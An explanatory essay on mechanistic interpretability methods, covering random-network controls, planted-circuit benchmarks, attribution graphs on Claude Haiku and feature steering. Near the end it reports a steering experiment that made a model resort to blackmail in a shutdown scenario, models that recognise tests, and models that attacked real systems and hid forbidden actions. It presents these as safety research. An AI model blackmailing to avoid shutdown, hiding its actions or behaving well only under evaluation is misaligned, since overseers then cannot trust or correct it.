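*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 spots that don't respond to the photographs will look significant by chance.

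Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT after replacing all its weights with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions in which the activations varied were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance.

The probe may well have picked up real information. A random network still gives different words different activations, so the average partly reflects which words a sentence contains, and those words are evidence of the reviewer's opinion. But it would be wrong to credit BERT's training with this information.

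The remedy they propose is to run the same analysis on many randomised copies of the network. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ the scores for $B$ random ones. The estimated probability of doing this well without training is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}}{B+1}$$

One study compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 20 random networks. The probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the probes on BERT's middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random networks.

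The sentiment result leaves open the possibility that BERT's layers add something. With 20 random networks, $\hat p$ cannot go below 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5 per cent level only if it beats all of them. If even one random network does as well, $\hat p$ rises to 0.095. The trained model's advantage also grew in the later layers, and a test with more random networks might have confirmed that advantage.

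The choice of what to randomise also matters. A third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. The word vectors already contain some geography, so the experiment kept them as trained and randomised only the layers above. This tested whether those layers add geographic information, and by the end of the network they clearly did.

Other methods have failed this kind of control. Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that maps meant to show which pixels an image classifier relies on can still look sensible after the classifier's weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders re-describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied them to random transformers and found apparently interpretable features. Even causal abstraction can succeed on random networks if the alignment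 map is flexible enough.

Méloux and colleagues call the random control a very low bar, because it cannot choose between two explanations of a trained network. For that, they want researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. If $q$ is a question about the network, $a(q)$ the true answer, $a_e(q)$ the answer according to explanation $e$, and $D$ the measure of error, the best explanation has the lowest average error:

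$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D\big(a(q),\, a_e(q)\big)\big]$$

If exactly one explanation of the permitted form achieves the minimum, it is identifiable.

The "a OR b" system shows that which explanations can be ruled out depends on the questions asked. In this system, a and b both equal the input unless an intervention changes them. The possible explanations are "the output copies a", "the output copies b" and "the output is a OR b", and all three correctly predict the output for every input. But when the input is 1 and a is set to 0, the system still outputs 1, which rules out "copies a". Setting b to 0 instead rules out "copies b", leaving only "a OR b".

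### Transformers with a planted circuit

Researchers can also build a transformer around a mechanism of their choice and then check whether a method finds it. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The resulting network runs exactly that program. However, most of its weights and activations are zero, unlike those of a trained network, so a method could work well on it and still fail on a trained one.

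To get more natural weights, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained transformers to contain a given circuit. They started from Geiger and colleagues' method, which trains a network to respond to interchange interventions as the chosen algorithm does. That method is not enough, because it never intervenes on the parts of the network outside the circuit.

Suppose a network is meant to compute $3x + 2$ in one component, A, but also has a component B that adds $x$ to the output and a component C that subtracts $x$. Normally B and C cancel out. If we run the network on $x = 1$ and give A its value from $x = 4$, the output is 14, as it should be if A computes $3x + 2$. But if we give B its value from $x = 4$ instead, the output changes from 5 to 8. B was supposed to be irrelevant but affects the answer, so the planted circuit, A, is not the whole mechanism.

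Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the output when they swap activations outside the circuit. The full training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{behaviour}} + \mathcal L_{\text{interchange}} + w\,\mathcal L_{\text{strict}}$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the new penalty. With it, swapping parts outside the circuit had little effect on the output. Without it, such parts often mattered. The collection has 86 of these transformers, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the name-completion circuit.

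They then compared methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, did best, while attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, did poorly. This reverses the result of Syed and colleagues, who had judged the methods against circuits found by hand.

Attribution patching may have failed on the planted circuits because the models' gradients were very small, not because the method is weak in general. Gupta and colleagues noticed the small gradients, which possibly arose because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right answer. Integrated gradients, a variant that averages gradients at several points between the two activations, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. In the earlier example, where the output is $e^2$ and $e$ goes from 1 to 0, the average slope is 1, which gives the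 correct change of −1.

The planted circuits are also imperfect as ground truth. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other inputs, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although replacing activations with zeros is known to be unreliable. Each model is tiny and runs a single algorithm, so a method's high scores here are weak evidence that it would work on large language models.

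### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that combines one planted circuit with four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Researchers submit results to public leaderboards and are scored on test data they have not seen. One track compares methods for finding circuits, and the other compares methods for locating the variables of a given algorithm.

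To score circuits, let $m$ be the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt. For a circuit $C$ in a model $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, there are two scores:

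$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the model's, so 0 is best. If $f$ is 0.5 for the smaller half of the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model perfectly, but CMD is 0.5.

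For the planted circuit, the benchmark instead reports how likely a method is to rank a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5. These are some of the results for name completion:

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Planted circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
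| Integrated gradients, varying inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Over all tasks, integrated gradients with varying inputs did best on both scores, but it was slightly worse than plain attribution patching at finding the planted circuit. Exact patching scored best on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it can miss joint effects because it tests each connection separately. The comparison also includes only one planted circuit, which is a small sample. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a faithful circuit has been correctly identified.

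Distributed alignment search did best in the track for variables. One variable was the position of the right answer among four choices. Averaged over layers in Gemma 2 2B, swaps of this variable worked 79 per cent of the time with distributed alignment search, 56 per cent with selected neurons, and 48 per cent with selected features from a sparse autoencoder. Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoder features are no better than neurons for locating variables.

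This track has no planted answer, so a low score could mean either that the method missed the variable or that the model doesn't have one. Distributed alignment search scored at most 66 per cent in any layer of Llama for carrying the one in addition. The later finding that Llama's sums hardly depend on the supposed carry directions makes the second explanation plausible.

In November 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of an open competition. One team averaged the scores of four circuit-finding methods and raised CPR on GPT-2's name completion from 1.85 to 2.43. Circuits with values this far above 1 favour the right answer much more strongly than the model itself does, so they describe the model poorly even though they do the task well. Another team kept only connections whose effect had the same sign across different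 samples of the data. Measured by CMD, this method did about as well as the best earlier ones on most tasks, but much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama. None of the new methods has a reported score on the planted circuit.

To locate variables, a team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search during training. In Llama, this raised the average accuracy for a city's country from 58 to 70 per cent, but it did not help with the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that a non-linear method may learn to compute the variable itself, and they ask for more controls. A random network would be a good control, because any gain that also appears there cannot come from what Llama has learned.

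### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that many of these problems come from claims that go beyond the experimental evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every study to specify the quantity being measured, the interventions considered, and the explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish.

Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

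- If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, refusal is decodable there. It does not follow that the layer computes it.
- If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. It does not follow that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of attack.
- If a particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, that is a fact about that prompt and need not hold for others.

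A lesion study of the microprocessor could show that a transistor stuck on keeps Donkey Kong from drawing its first frame, but not that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

Joshi and colleagues think that claims about single prompts are mostly impossible to verify without special data. That seems too pessimistic when the claim specifies an exact change to the activations, because a researcher can run the prompt again with that change. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts. To find out what the model would have done if it had classified a request as harmless, a researcher has to know which change to the activations alters that classification and nothing else.

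The other paper, *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), adopts a rule from economics that researchers who claim a causal effect should state the assumptions that let them infer it from their data. It lists such assumptions for each method. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the circuit includes every relevant pathway and that the patch does not activate a dormant one, and a large patching effect does not confirm either assumption.

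They propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy supports it. The paper should list its assumptions in a numbered section, test at least one of them or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

Lin and Liu audited 30 interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Between 19 and 26 of the papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that link the score to the claim. The range reflects different ways of resolving disagreements between the two coders.

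The first of these numbers is very weak evidence. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. They also often disagreed about whether a paper discussed its assumptions at all. A smaller audit of ten papers is better evidence. A single coder also searched the main text of these papers and found no such section, although six of them discussed some assumptions. But Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, so the result does not show how common the omission is in the field.

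Lin and Liu are also too hard on the name-completion study, which they fault for ignoring parallel pathways. In that study, Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, tested whether the circuit was complete, and reported large failures in the worst case. In an assumptions section, they would mostly have gathered these results in one place and explained what the results meant for the main claim. Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate and want reviewers to check that each assumption comes with a result that could prove it wrong.

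## Claude planning a rhyme and reasoning in two steps

A language model in everyday use has no planted circuit to check an explanation against, and often nobody knows which algorithm to look for. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for generating a candidate explanation from a model's activity on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influenced one another on the way to a particular output token. The graph describes a substitute for the model, so the researchers then test it by intervening on the model itself.

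### Building a replacement model

Single neurons in language models often respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them. If so, ablating one neuron disturbs several concepts at once.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs with a much larger number of units, of which only a few are active at a time. They call these units features. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of the MLP there. The feature activations $a^\ell$ and the imitation $\hat y^\ell$ are

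$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k\le\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}a^k$$

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent.

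Swapping these features in for the MLPs gives an imperfect replacement model. On a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original 50 per cent of the time. That test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers build a closer copy of the original model. They add back the transcoder's error at each point and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this local replacement model from the full one above. The local model's outputs match the original's exactly because the corrections force them to, so the match is no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

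### Linear effects and pruning

With attention and normalisation frozen, every direct effect between features is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its weight to feature $t$ is $w_{s\to t}$, the edge between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

The input to feature $t$, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, if a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. If a "say a capital" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 1, it contributes 3, for a total of 5. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate such effects, but here they are exact within the local replacement model, though only there.

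Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take absolute values and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I$$

If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", that path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A direct edge of 0.1 from "Dallas" to "Austin" would bring the total to 0.3. Removing the nodes and edges with little influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

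A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention, which kept them from adjusting the explanation to fit the results. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping from written descriptions of the features. It recovered a group for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 prompts that require two steps to reach a capital city.

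### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The attribution graph contains both a two-step route through Texas and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The memorised link appears as direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

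Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited groups of features in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The model therefore seems to process the two parts of the question along partly separate paths.

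They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified its "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This works like an interchange intervention in which the variable is the state. The two-step algorithm would produce this new answer, whereas a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have left the answer unchanged. Other swaps also worked, but the features for places that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

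The experiment does not measure how much each route contributes to the ordinary answer. A strong enough intervention on "California" could overwhelm a shortcut that normally contributes a lot. Lindsey and colleagues therefore present the case as proof that two-step reasoning occurs here alongside the shortcut, and do not claim that the model answers every such question this way.

Haiku also uses parallel routes for addition. For 36 + 59, one route estimates the size of the sum and another works out the last digit from 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, from 6 + 6. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Someone who used this description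 as the hypothesis would have searched for the wrong variables, so here it helped to start from the graph.

### The rabbit at the end of the line

In the second case, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected to find that the model, which produces one token at a time, wrote most of the line without planning its ending and only then chose a word that rhymed and made sense.

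The graph instead contained important features at the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound "it" promoted features for "rabbit" and "habit", which led to the features that produced "rabbit" at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for making a comparison, which helped produce "like" earlier in the line.

Several interventions supported this account:

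- Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit", with different words leading up to it.
- Suppressing both candidates and adding a "green" feature from another poem changed the probable last word to "green". It worked only at the line break and had no effect at other positions.
- When the researchers let the model write the whole line again, its structure changed to suit the new ending. They sampled 500 lines for each experiment.

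To test whether this extended beyond one couplet, the researchers injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature as the model completed 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a line about moonlight ending in "light", the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense but no longer rhymes, so this test shows only that the features can determine a line's last word. Suppressing "rabbit" in the original couplet is better evidence about the model's own plan. In another published example, injecting "rabbit" produced a line about "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

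The 70 per cent figure also doesn't measure how often Haiku plans its rhymes. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or Haiku may sometimes improvise.

### How far steering tests a graph

Adding or subtracting a feature's direction to change behaviour is called steering. In these experiments the researchers usually set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger intervention than removing them. Some swaps needed even stronger steering. In one, the researchers used features from an English prompt to change the instruction from "opposite" to "synonym" in English, French and Chinese prompts. The model gave a synonym in the right language each time, which is good evidence that the languages share a representation of the operation.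 But the answer changed only when the researchers raised the new features to about four times their natural strength, and the published result used six times.

The activations an intervention produces may never occur naturally, so they may work through a pathway that is normally inactive. Some confirmations are also trivial, because the method holds the activations before a chosen layer at the values the change implies, which forces features before that layer to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. However, they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so the result does not test a precise prediction about where the effect should arise.

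Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically and found that their estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the local replacement model pointed in much the same direction as those in the original model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over later layers, which makes long chains in a graph less trustworthy than short ones.

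### What the graphs leave out

The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from these successes. Some of the failures come from reconstruction error. The corrections for this error appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. When Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

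Freezing attention also hides why a head attended to a particular word, so a graph shows only what information the head moved. If "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and "Aunt" comes up again, the graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction of a second one. It omits the key step, in which induction heads match the second "Aunt" with the first. In multiple-choice questions, it omits the step that finds the right option. Path patching to a head's queries and keys is better for studying these steps.

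A graph also shows only active features, but a feature's inactivity can matter too. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and that familiar names suppress. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing what suppressed them. The researchers found these features by comparing that prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

The most serious problem is that the replacement may use a mechanism the model lacks. Suppose the model computes $b$ from $a$ at layer 2 and the answer from $b$ at layer 5. A transcoder feature for $a$ can write directly to both layers, with no feature for $b$. The replacement then gives the same answer as the model on ordinary inputs, but setting $b$ by hand changes only the real model's answer. The penalty for active features can favor this shortcut, because it uses one feature instead of a chain.

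Ameisen and colleagues compared two kinds of transcoder on the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to…". The per-layer transcoder produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" steps, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. In graphs of a single capital-city analogy, the average path had 3.7 steps with the per-layer transcoder and 2.3 with the cross-layer one. Cross-layer graphs are easier to read, but if the original model reinforces "Copenhagen" layer by layer, they leave out that reinforcement.

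Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features.

### Features that look alike

Researchers normally label a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it directly promotes. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, show that these labels are often a poor guide to what steering will do. They asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

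The two features had different effects because they connect to different features. The effective one led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other led to features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. Goel and colleagues therefore asked for the code for green while inhibiting the other feature, and the answer changed to the code for blue.

Finding the relevant connections takes some care. All features share the residual stream, so even features that are never active together can have a large weight between them. If $V_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $\mathbb E$ is an average over many texts, the researchers rank connections by

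$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}$$

This measure is zero for two features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues, who introduced it, warn that it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time.

In a test with ten groups of three to five similar features, Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which one would steer the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5:

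| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were thus barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but the predictions remained poor, and ten groups are a small sample.

Goel and colleagues also applied the idea to an emotion concept, desperation, in Claude Haiku 4.5. In their scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several features related to desperation, one connected to features that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Only adding that first feature made the model resort to blackmail.

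So an internal representation of an emotion can have a large causal effect on what a model does. The experiment identifies this feature as a good candidate to monitor. It does not show that the model feels desperate, nor does it show that the feature causes blackmail without steering, since the unsteered model refused.

### Reading activations with the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, also from 2026, translates the activations at a middle layer into words for the concepts they represent. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another, here the activations at one layer and the model's later activity. It varies from one position in a text to the next, so the lens uses the average over $n$ positions:

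$$\bar J_\ell = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n J_{\ell,i}$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy slopes that spoil the average. If two positions have a slope of 2 and a third has a slope of −10, for example, the average is −2, which has the wrong sign for most of them. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how much weight to give each one:

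$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c w_c\,\bar J_{\ell,c}$$

In practice the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The new lens also computes the slopes differently and filters out spurious words. In the researchers' tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

The lens is based on effects on later activity, so its readings are more closely connected to the model's behaviour than an ordinary probe's. But the average slope it uses can be wrong for a particular prompt, and confirming that a concept affects the answer still requires an intervention.

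### Neurons or features

Trained features were meant to be better units to intervene on than neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found in their evaluations that features were easier to interpret and accounted for more of the model's computation. But features can be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. The researchers work around this by grouping features by hand, so the units they intervene on depend partly on their judgement.

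Other researchers had similar trouble. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that by 2024 and 2025 different teams had produced different feature maps of the same model. Features that had seemed precise turned out to respond to loosely related or unrelated text. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons for locating variables.

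In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon, in an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *I Can See Everything*. A famous neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers, including Cammarata, took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

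On this view, a neuron with several meanings usually started with one and developed the others from it, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters, and to some Bengali text. The strings turned out to be "pr" words when decoded, as did the Bengali when translated.

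In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity) have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In the older GPT-2 XL, about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. A 2023 project of Cammarata's had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons.

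With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The definition of one job is a larger source of uncertainty. Mowshowitz points out that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent compares figures that are not equivalent. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture".

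The looseness matters because a person shown a neuron's strongest examples can often invent a theme that unites them. The pool tables and snail shells are more convincing because they test whether the theme predicts responses to new images, and it could have failed. An intervention would also test the neuron's effects, which could differ between two neurons with similar descriptions, as they did between the two "green" features.

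Nanda also objects that, even if every neuron had a clear label, knowing part of what a neuron does wouldn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. In Nanda's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata in effect responds to this kind of worry by proposing to map the whole network, because each neuron that researchers understand constrains the explanations of its neighbours. That may make mapping everything easier than extracting one vague concept such as deception, though Cammarata calls the more ambitious part of this argument highly speculative.

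Neurons are more practical to intervene on because they are parts of the model itself, so changing one requires no transcoder and leaves no reconstruction error. Features may still be the better unit where a concept is spread over many neurons, and the audit does not show how often that happens in the computations that matter most.

### From full explanations to targeted questions

By the time of Cammarata's essay, one of the largest interpretability teams had given up trying to explain whole models, and another was changing its approach. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks safety problems it is well placed to solve and measures its progress on tasks where a method can visibly fail. In the talk *Our Pivot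 To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test could pass it and still be unsafe.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research into how models think and generalise at other levels of description.

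Lindsey gives two practical reasons. First, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Second, models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these incidents. Such questions often concern a single decision, so researchers may only need to find out whether the model represented its situation as a test and whether changing that representation would have changed what it did.

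The attribution graphs had already shown that a general map would be hard to use for safety. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues warned that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only slight evidence that it was safe, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.
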